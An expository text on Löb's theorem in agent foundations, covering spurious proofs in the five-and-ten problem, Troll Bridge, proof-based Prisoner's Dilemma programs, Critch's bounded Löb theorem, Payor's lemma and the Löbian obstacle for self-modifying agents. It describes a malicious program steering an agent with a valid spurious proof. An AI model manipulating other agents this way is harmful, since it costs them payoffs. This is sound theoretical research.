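Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the precise model to Vladimir Slepnev. The model formalises updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed for situations where the agent's surroundings depend on what it decides, not only on what its action causes.

In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, one box contains 1,000, and a second contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes this as a program in which the predictor runs the agent's own code. T can then prove that taking only the second box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, so the agent takes only the second. An agent that treated the contents of the boxes as independent of its choice would take both and get 1,000.

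The arrow in A = a → U = u is the ordinary conditional, which is true whenever the agent does not do a. But the agent needs to know what would happen if it did a. Its program determines its action, so any other action is logically impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) calls conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and discusses proof search as one way to formalise them.

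### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The world program pays 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The agent can read this program and its own.

Suppose the agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. This looks safe, since taking 10 yields more.

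Let s be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", or in symbols

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

Now reason in T:

1. Suppose T proves s.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of s, unless it has already found another sentence that favours 5. Either way it takes 5.
3. The world program pays 5 for this, so the first half of s is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of s is true because its condition is false.
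5. Therefore s is true.

So T proves □s → s, and by Löb's theorem T proves s. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Löb's theorem rules out the outcome in which T does not prove s and the agent takes 10, leaving the one in which T proves s and the agent takes 5. Each outcome is coherent by itself, so both would seem possible without the theorem.

T also proves the sentence we wanted the agent to use, "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 10". This does not contradict s. Together the two sentences imply that the agent does not take 10, which is true.

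The proof of s is a spurious proof. It is a valid proof that an action has a bad outcome, but the claim is true only because finding the proof stops the agent from taking the action. More thought would not help the agent, because the proof contains no error.

### What the argument assumes about the search

Step 2 of the argument goes from "T proves s" to "the agent finds a proof". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the whole problem may come from confusing these two claims. If the search has no time limit, the agent either finds a proof and takes 5 or runs forever. If the search has a limit, the shortest proof of s might be too long to find in time. The argument then needs a large limit and a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which the next section covers.

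The same post objects that an agent which only looks for one kind of sentence no longer tries to maximise its payoff. That is fair of the agent above, which takes 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. If an agent treats both actions alike, nothing so far favours s over the opposite sentence, "taking 5 yields 0, and taking 10 yields 10". A sound T cannot prove both, because together with the true payoffs they would rule out both actions. Which one it proves must depend on some fact about the search.

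To work out which facts matter, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program can search through all the proofs of T and stop if it finds a proof of a given sentence, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether T proves that sentence. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that T proves the action yields. Then it takes the action with the highest kept payoff.

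Suppose the list for 5 begins with 5, and the list for 10 begins with 0. T proves that taking 5 yields 5, so the agent keeps 5 for that action. Now suppose T proves A = 5. Then T proves that the agent does not take 10, and therefore that taking 10 yields 0. Since 0 is first on the list for 10, the agent keeps 0 and never reaches the true payoff. It compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. So T proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 5.

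The argument fails if the list for 10 begins with 10, since the agent would then keep 10. In general, the agent keeps either the true payoff of an action or the first payoff on its list. T can prove a wrong payoff only if it proves that the agent does not take the action, and in that case it proves every payoff for that action, including the first one listed. Benson-Tilsen uses this to predict what the agent will do from the first entries and the true payoffs alone. If ties go to 10, his theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem:

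| First payoff on the list for 5 | First payoff on the list for 10 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the agent takes the larger bill only because of the tie rule. If ties went to 5, it would take 5. So details of the program that look irrelevant can determine which bill it takes.

### Valid proofs from elsewhere

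An agent might also receive proofs from another program. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that checks any proof it receives. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

A malicious program looks for a proof of the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5", and gives the agent any proof it finds. If such a proof exists, the agent will take action 1, and the sentence will be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no mistake, and takes action 1, so it gets 5 less than it could have.

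An agent can safely believe the conclusion of any proof it has checked, as the previous section explained. The conclusion is true here too, but the agent should not have based its choice on it. A sentence about an agent's own action can satisfy "true if I prove it" because the proof causes the action, but that proof may show nothing about how the payoff depends on the choice.

Slepnev's example also works if the proof search is designed badly rather than maliciously. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out 10. A proof of the actual payoff has to follow this calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it, since it only has to show that the agent never reaches it. A search that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one. If the calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice on the basis of a spurious proof.

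### Defying proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that blocks spurious proofs: if you prove that you will not do a, do a. In Slepnev's oracle model, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If T proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that T proves A = a → U = u. Give up if some action has no such payoff.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

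Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. To see how it helps in the five-and-ten problem, suppose T proves that taking 10 yields 0. T also proves that taking 10 yields 10, so it proves that the agent does not take 10. By step 1, the agent then takes 10 (or 5, if T has ruled that out as well and the agent checks it first). Either way, T has proved something false. A sound T therefore never proves that taking 10 yields 0. Step 1 never takes effect, and the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes 10.

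Consistency would not be enough here. Suppose the agent reasons in PA⁺, the consistent but unsound system from the first section, and checks 10 before 5 in step 1. PA⁺ proves its own inconsistency, and hence that it proves everything, including A ≠ 10. So PA⁺ proves that the agent takes 10 at the first check, and therefore that A ≠ 5. But PA⁺ does not in fact prove A ≠ 10, so the agent goes on to the second check, finds the proof of A ≠ 5, and takes 5, whatever the payoffs are.

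Choosing the search order can achieve the same result as the rule. If every list in Benson-Tilsen's model begins with the highest possible payoff, a proof that the agent will not take some action would make that action look as good as possible. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other choice of first entries guarantees the best available payoff in every problem where the payoff depends only on the action and T can prove each action's payoff. Other orders can succeed in a particular case, as the table shows, but only if the true payoffs happen to suit them.

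Under this rule, the agent cannot predict its own choice. It takes 10, but T cannot prove this. If T did, it would also prove that the agent does not take 5, and the rule would then make the agent take 5. Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule, and that the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

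No real program has a halting oracle either. Slepnev used one to avoid two problems with ordinary proof searches. If the search has a length limit, that limit is arbitrary. If it has none, the agent may find a spurious proof before the intended one and stop there. With the oracle and the rule, the agent takes whichever action T proves to be best, if T is sound and proves a payoff for every action. This gives "the best action" a clear meaning even though the agent's choice is already determined.

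### Troll Bridge

The rule of defying proofs creates a new problem, which Abram Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The payoffs are:

| | T is consistent | T is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

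Take a simple agent that crosses if T proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10", and otherwise stays where it is. Let b be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Reason in T:

1. Suppose T proves b.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so only if T proves that crossing yields +10, so T proves this.
3. T can verify that it has this proof, so T also proves that the agent crosses.
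4. T therefore proves that the payoff is both −10 and +10, which makes T inconsistent.
5. So the troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

Steps 2 to 5 show that if T proves b, then b is true. T therefore proves □b → b, and by Löb's theorem it proves b. If T is consistent, the agent stays where it is and gets 0. Demski's own agent compares all the payoffs it can prove, but the argument is much the same.

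Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a shorter argument, close to the one in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. If the agent crosses, T has proved that crossing yields +10. T then also proves that the agent crosses and gets +10, which happens only if T is consistent. T therefore proves its own consistency, so by the theorem it is inconsistent.

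This differs from the five-and-ten problem, where T proved that the agent would not take 10, so anything followed from the assumption that it did. Here a consistent T does not prove that the agent stays, because "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10" would then follow trivially and the agent would cross. The agent thus follows a version of Nesov's rule without a separate step for it. It crosses only in nonstandard models where T has a "proof" of 0 = 1, and the troll destroys the bridge in those models, so the agent judges crossing entirely by them.

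### Is it a mistake not to cross?

Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proofs has to stay, because to cross it would need to prove that its logic is consistent, and it can't. But he objects to the agent's reasons for staying. We would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would be destroyed. It also seems to reason as if its choice could make PA inconsistent.

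Eisenstat calls the reasoning causally backwards. The agent's proof search causes its action, but the argument goes from the action back to what the search must have found. This is valid logic, and an observer who saw the agent cross would be right to infer that T was inconsistent. But when we decide what to do, we normally consider an action's effects and treat its causes as fixed.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the agent's decision not to cross. The commenter argues that the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which would mean that it was inconsistent and that the bridge would blow up. Demski replies that this would be a bad way to choose a chess move. A player who assumes that only a fool would make a certain move, and that a fool would then play badly, may reject the move without looking at the position, even though it looks foolish only because the player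 avoids it.

The disagreement doesn't change what the agent that needs proofs does, so Demski also considers an agent that assigns probabilities and gives probability 1 to everything T proves. This agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if they tie. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent's reason for crossing is that it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

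Suppose T proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent was certain that crossing would yield −10, so crossing could not have had the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, so the troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10. As before, Löb's theorem then implies that T proves that crossing yields −10.

The size of the loss hardly matters. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross for a gain of 10 even if it would lose only 0.000001 when the bridge was destroyed. An agent weighing a small risk against a large benefit would cross, so the refusal looks like a mistake. The agent's reasoning that crossing would mean it is insane resembles the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action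 by what it would be evidence for, seems to recommend not smoking, although abstaining cannot remove the lesion.

Another objection in the discussion is that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent's program, such as its default action. Demski answers that one can change the troll to punish whatever counts as a bad reason for that particular agent. This preserves the paradox but makes the problem more contrived. He agrees that such cases are rare, and uses them to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

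### Exploration and proof length

Occasionally trying an action at random helps an agent correct some self-fulfilling beliefs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes its expectations from a simulated betting market. A trader in this market can bet heavily that one action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet is never settled and the trader can repeat it in the next round without losing anything. If the agent sometimes took the action anyway, the trader would lose money.

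On the bridge, however, Demski shows that the argument from Löb's theorem still works if the troll also punishes crossing at random. He also claims, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, could cross safely many times and then stop for good once it found the argument. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, may also fail to cross if every trial ends in an explosion. But it can succeed if it starts out confident enough, while the agent that reasons logically ends up refusing to cross, regardless of its initial beliefs.

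Uncertainty about hardware does not solve the problem either. If an agent thinks that only a fault in its circuits would make it take the other action, it can assign that action a positive probability, but it will then judge the action by what would happen to a damaged agent.

Another approach is to trust a conditional only if it has a short proof. Eisenstat devised his example as a counterexample to a conjecture of this kind by Scott Garrabrant. When the agent's search has a length limit, the length of the proof that crossing does not pay grows only with the logarithm of that limit. T also proves that crossing pays, since a step-by-step computation of the agent's run shows that it does not cross. This second proof must be longer than the limit, because the agent would find a shorter one and cross. The short proof is therefore the one that supports the conclusion that seems wrong.

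*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by also assuming that PA is consistent. The intended payoff then follows quickly from assuming that the agent crosses, while deriving a contradiction takes longer. But Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because a rule like Nesov's protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but also makes them refuse to cross the bridge. He suggests that avoiding both problems may require a full theory of what would follow if a program did something other than what it actually does.

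## Cooperation between programs, and reasoners with limited proof searches

In the five-and-ten problem, a self-fulfilling proof leads an agent to take the smaller bill. Such proofs can also lead two programs to an outcome they both prefer, even if they search only proofs up to a certain length.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first:

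| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by both cooperating.

Now suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different program. Mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submitted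 anything else would face defection and get at most 1. The arrangement is fragile, because both programs defect if one player adds a comment to the code or rewrites the program in another language.

FairBot searches for a proof in a formal theory T that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues analysed a FairBot with an unlimited proof search. This version needs a halting oracle, so no computer could run it.

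### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let a be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let b be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". T can describe both programs, so it proves □b → a and □a → b. Now reason in T:

1. □(a and b) → (□a and □b), by D1 and D2.
2. □(a and b) → (a and b), from line 1 and the two programs' rules.
3. a and b, by Löb's theorem.

T therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Their code can differ, as long as each follows the rule.

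Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty whether two bounded FairBots would cooperate, and around 95% wrongly predicted defection. The usual reasoning is that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain.

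If each program runs the other's code to see what it does, the result is an endless regress. A proof about a program can avoid this because it need not retrace the program's run. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a single sentence ψ, which here amounts to "if T proves this sentence, both programs cooperate". T derives ψ from the programs' rules, then derives that ψ is provable, and then that both programs cooperate. The derivation has a fixed number of lines, none of which requires a further level of "proves that the other proves".

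### When a self-fulfilling proof is useful

FairBot benefits from a self-fulfilling proof because its rule depends on what its opponent will do, and the proof establishes that. A spurious proof, by contrast, doesn't show what an agent would gain from the action the agent rejects. If T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its opponent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if only FairBot defects. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

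Löb's theorem can also lead programs to defect against each other. Suppose a program looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Let p be "this program defects against a copy of itself". If T proves p, the program finds the proof and defects. T can prove this implication, □p → p, so by Löb's theorem T proves p. Both copies therefore find a proof of p and defect.

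No program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent does. Critch gives this reply to the objection that FairBot should defect at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that print their choices at the same time. Neither printout affects the other, so a FairBot that printed "defect" would seem to get 3 instead of 2. But FairBot reads its opponent's source code before either program has chosen, and that is how a program benefits from its own cooperation.

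### The objection from unlimited proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Write □_k p for "T has a proof of p with at most k characters". The derivability conditions do not hold for □_k with a fixed k. For example, D2 fails because proofs of p and p → q may each fit within k characters while the resulting proof of q does not. D1 and D3 have a similar problem, since verifying a k-character proof inside T may take more than k characters.

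Replacing □ with □_k in Löb's rule gives a false statement, because for any fixed k, T proves □_k p → p for every sentence p, provable or not. As with explicit reflection, this takes only a finite check of all strings of up to k characters, which either finds a proof of p or refutes □_k p.

So T proves that if some proof of at most a million characters ends in 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1. The objection is therefore right about any single fixed limit, and a bounded version of the theorem needs a different statement.

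### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch lets the limit on proof length grow with a number k. For a formula p(k) about k and a computable function f, □_f p(k) means "T has a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters".

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose f grows fast enough. If T proves "for every k, □_f p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

A single proof in T now has to cover all values of k, so checking the cases one at a time is no longer enough. If p(k) is ⊥ for every k, the hypothesis amounts to a proof in T of T's consistency, and the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

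How fast f must grow depends on how long proofs become when T reasons about them. Critch measures length in characters, because a proof with only three lines could still be too long for any computer to store. He assumes that T can write a number k with roughly log k characters, as binary notation does, and that proofs can introduce abbreviations for long expressions. He also assumes a function E that limits the cost of verification, so that for every n and q, T proves

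□_n q → □_E(n) □_n q.

This is a bounded form of D3. It means that if q has a proof of n characters, then a proof of at most E(n) characters verifies that such a proof exists. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for theorem provers designed for easy checking, since checking mostly consists of comparing strings. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, so f(k) = k is more than enough. But this is an estimate, and he does not prove a bound on E for a particular system.

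### Why the limit has to grow

The proof of the bounded theorem follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that f outgrows E(g(k)). Each line below holds in T for every k beyond some point:

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), by a fixed-point lemma for formulas with a variable.
2. □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k).
3. □_g ψ(k) → p(k), from line 2 and the hypothesis.
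4. ψ(k), from lines 1 and 3.
5. □_g ψ(k).
6. p(k), from lines 3 and 5.

For line 2, T builds a proof of p(k) from a proof of ψ(k), which has at most g(k) characters, and a proof of □_g ψ(k), which has at most E(g(k)) characters. Combining them adds about log k characters, and the total is below f(k) once k is large enough.

Line 5 shows why k has to vary. Lines 1 to 4 give one proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for every k beyond a certain point. Proving ψ(k) in T for a particular k takes a few more lines, which substitute k into the general result. The added length that depends on k comes mostly from writing k itself, which takes about log k characters. Since g(k) grows faster than that, the proof of ψ(k) eventually fits within g(k) characters. If the limit were fixed in advance, the general proof might already exceed it.

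The theorem therefore applies to searches of finite length, but only above the threshold K. A program limited to proofs of 10 characters cannot prove even something as easy as the fact that DefectBot defects. Critch and colleagues expect a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be plenty for that proof.

### DupocBot

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limited search. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It always halts, so it is an ordinary program.

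Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this for all k at once from the program's code. The hypothesis of the bounded theorem therefore holds with f(k) = k, and two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate whenever k is large enough.

Critch also proves a result for different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program cooperates whenever there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation within its limit, plus an allowance of extra characters for longer opponents. If this allowance grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code, any two such programs cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough. For instance, if E is linear, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length suffices.

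The programs can also act at random. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and defects otherwise. If the proof limit is large enough and q is at least one half, two copies playing each other both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

None of these results shows that a program could find the proof in a reasonable time. If it tries all strings in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program could try a known proof of cooperation first and stop immediately. In 2022 they conjectured that two DupocBots with a better search method could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, but they left the question open.

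They also suggest that the results may extend to reasoners that do not use formal proofs. Such a reasoner would have to be able to represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. For the theorem to apply, its beliefs would also have to satisfy bounded versions of the derivability conditions.

### A proof checked by computer

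Critch's argument applies to any proof system that satisfies his assumptions, so it remained to show that a specific system does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". An extra axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but doesn't specify which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

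For this system they prove that the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of n symbols is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. The 2022 paper had assumed a linear limit. The weaker result is enough because the bounded theorem requires verification only for proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, and a polynomial in such a length still grows far more slowly than k.

The argument has been formalised in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them in the part that proves the limit on verification. Language-model agents wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks the proofs, but they do have to check that the definitions express the intended meaning. Everything else is built on ten definitions and an existing library of formalised logic.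 The formalisation confirms that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for all sufficiently large k, but it does not compute how large k must be.

The same work settles how DupocBot(k) plays against CupodBot(k), which "cooperates unless proof of defection" and is the generous program from above with a limit on its search. As Critch and colleagues had conjectured, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, but a proof system might treat the symbols for the two actions differently. In the new system, swapping these symbols turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects. If both found one, CupodBot would defect and DupocBot would have proved something false, which is impossible because the system is sound. So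 neither finds a proof, and each takes its default action. This holds for every k, and the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

The formalisation also uncovered an error in the 2022 paper. DIMCID(k) defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. The paper said that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against every program. If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, the conditional follows trivially, because its first part is false. DIMCID then finds a proof of the conditional and defects. Since a short proof of defection would lead DIMCID to defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does. The proof it finds is very much like a spurious proof, and CooperateBot loses its payoff as a result.

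### Outcomes that are still open

Duclaux and colleagues consider twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. They determine the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed.

A proof of what a program does can be longer than the program's search limit. Let AntiBot(k) be a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. A sound proof system therefore has no such proof within the limit, and AntiBot(k) defects. The sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against itself" is true, but every proof of it has more than k symbols.

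The limit on proof length matters when DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search, also limited to k symbols, fails. If DupocBot finds such a proof, both programs cooperate; otherwise it defects and gets a payoff of 3.

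Duclaux and colleagues prove that success would let the system show, in a proof of about k symbols, that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, the system can prove by a finite check that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this takes at least nᵉ symbols for some e greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

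PrudentBot, another program from Bárász and colleagues, runs into a related difficulty in the unbounded theory. It cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against DefectBot. The second test lets PrudentBot take advantage of CooperateBot. But if the opponent also searches for proofs, proving that it defects against DefectBot requires proving that its search fails, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency. The unbounded PrudentBot therefore carries out the second test in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The bounded version works in only one system, so a proof that an opponent's search fails can again be too long for it to find. Two bounded PrudentBots either both cooperate or both defect, depending on the lengths of these proofs.

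### Payor's lemma

James Payor, who researches AI and formal verification, liked these results but wasn't satisfied with Löb's theorem as an explanation of how the programs choose. He wanted each program to cooperate when it can prove that, if it cooperates, its opponent will too. His method relies on a simpler result than Löb's theorem.

**Payor's lemma.** If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

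The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs no fixed-point sentence ψ and no D3.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's rule, so whenever Payor's hypothesis holds, Löb's does too. Löb's law makes □(□x → x) and □x equivalent in T, so the two hypotheses are equivalent when □ means provability in T. Payor's lemma therefore does not help T prove anything new, but its proof makes weaker assumptions about □ than the proof of Löb's theorem does. Payor mentions that he works on models of proof in which Löb's theorem does not hold.

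Payor's lemma can be applied to cooperation among any number of programs. Let E be the sentence "all of them cooperate", and suppose each program cooperates if T proves □E → E, meaning that if their cooperation is provable, it happens. Because every program follows this rule, T proves □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, T proves E, so they all cooperate. Critch has written up this approach and claims that it leads to shorter proofs than those that use Löb's theorem. Shorter proofs could allow programs with limited searches to cooperate at a lower search limit.

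The following rule for two programs is closer to Payor's description. Program A cooperates if T proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates", and B follows the same rule with the names exchanged. Let a and b stand for their cooperation. Since a implies □b → a, T proves □a → □(□b → a). B cooperates if □(□b → a) holds, so T proves □a → b. This meets A's condition, so A cooperates, and by symmetry so does B. An earlier program by Critch and colleagues instead searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", without "provably". They use the bounded Löb theorem to show that two copies of it cooperate.

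We can see the difference from FairBot by reading □p as just p. D1, D2 and D3 still hold under this reading, but Löb's theorem does not. The rules of two FairBots now require only that each cooperate if the other does, so both can defect. Payor's condition becomes E → E, which is always true, so all the programs cooperate.

Under this reading, however, a program with Payor's rule would also cooperate with DefectBot. Ordinary provability prevents this because, by Löb's theorem, T proves □E → E only if it proves E. If T is sound, E is then true and nobody defects. So the programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem, but we need the theorem to show that defectors cannot exploit them.

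If the box in □E → E covers only proofs of up to j characters, T proves the implication for every group of programs, by the finite check described earlier. The proof may be extremely long, but a program that searched far enough beyond j characters would find it and then cooperate with DefectBot.

### What the programs can rely on

DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof, within the limit, that its opponent cooperates. For a match between two copies, T can prove in advance that any such proof would be right, because finding it makes both copies cooperate. This argument does not extend to proofs about anything that the programs' choices do not affect.

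People who accept that T is sound can conclude that DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. T cannot prove this, even when the opponent is DefectBot. Consider the claim "for every k, DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot". If T were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and for large enough k, DupocBot(k) would find such a proof and cooperate. If T is consistent, no such proof exists and DupocBot(k) always defects. T can prove each step of this argument, so it proves that the claim is equivalent to its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T therefore cannot prove the claim. For any particular k, T can check the whole search and so prove that DupocBot(k) defects. DupocBot doesn't need the general claim to play, because its rule requires only a proof about its current opponent.

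## Trusting a successor that reasons in the same system

DupocBot needs a proof about only one opponent at a time, but an agent that hands its work over to a new program has to approve in advance everything that program will do.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" if each one can approve a successor built on the same principles, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely.

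### The model and the obstacle

Take the agent from the first section, which opens a valve only after proving that the tank will not overflow. Suppose it can now replace itself with a faster program. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if b happens, the tank does not overflow". The model has four premises:

1. The agent performs an act b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. Building a successor is an act, so the agent must prove that it is safe.
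3. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same T. If it finds no proof it does nothing, which is harmless.
4. The agent does not know which acts the successor will choose.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the last premise the Vingean principle. If the agent could work out exactly what the successor would do, the successor would hardly be smarter than the agent. The agent may read the successor's code and verify that the motor moves only after a valid proof, but it may not run the code in advance to see which act comes out. It therefore has to reason about every act b at once:

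1. If the successor does b, then T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

Suppose a successor takes an act b only if it has proved that b is safe in T, the system it shares with the agent. The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code. To conclude that everything the successor does is safe, the agent also needs reflection for every b, meaning a proof in T that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those acts that it already proves safe.

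Suppose one possible act is to leave the valve open all night, which would flood the tank. If T is sound, it has no proof that this act is safe, so it cannot prove line 2 for the act either. The agent therefore cannot rule out that the successor will find a "proof" and leave the valve open. If T did prove every possible act safe, there would be no point in having the successor check.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent, so it is not caused by a flaw in the successor. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, an agent that considers modifying itself cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the modification is sound.

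### Successors with weaker systems

The argument succeeds if the successor uses a weaker system that T can prove reliable. For example, suppose the agent uses PA*, which is PA plus trust in PA, and the successor uses PA. Line 2 becomes "if PA proves Safe(b), then b is safe", which is an axiom of PA*, so the agent can approve the successor without knowing what it will do.

But the successor reasons in PA, so it cannot approve another program that uses PA. It could approve only a program that uses a weaker system, such as a finite part of PA. The designers can postpone this by starting with a stronger system. If the first agent's system has a hundred layers of trust above PA, each generation loses one layer, and the hundredth successor reasons in PA.

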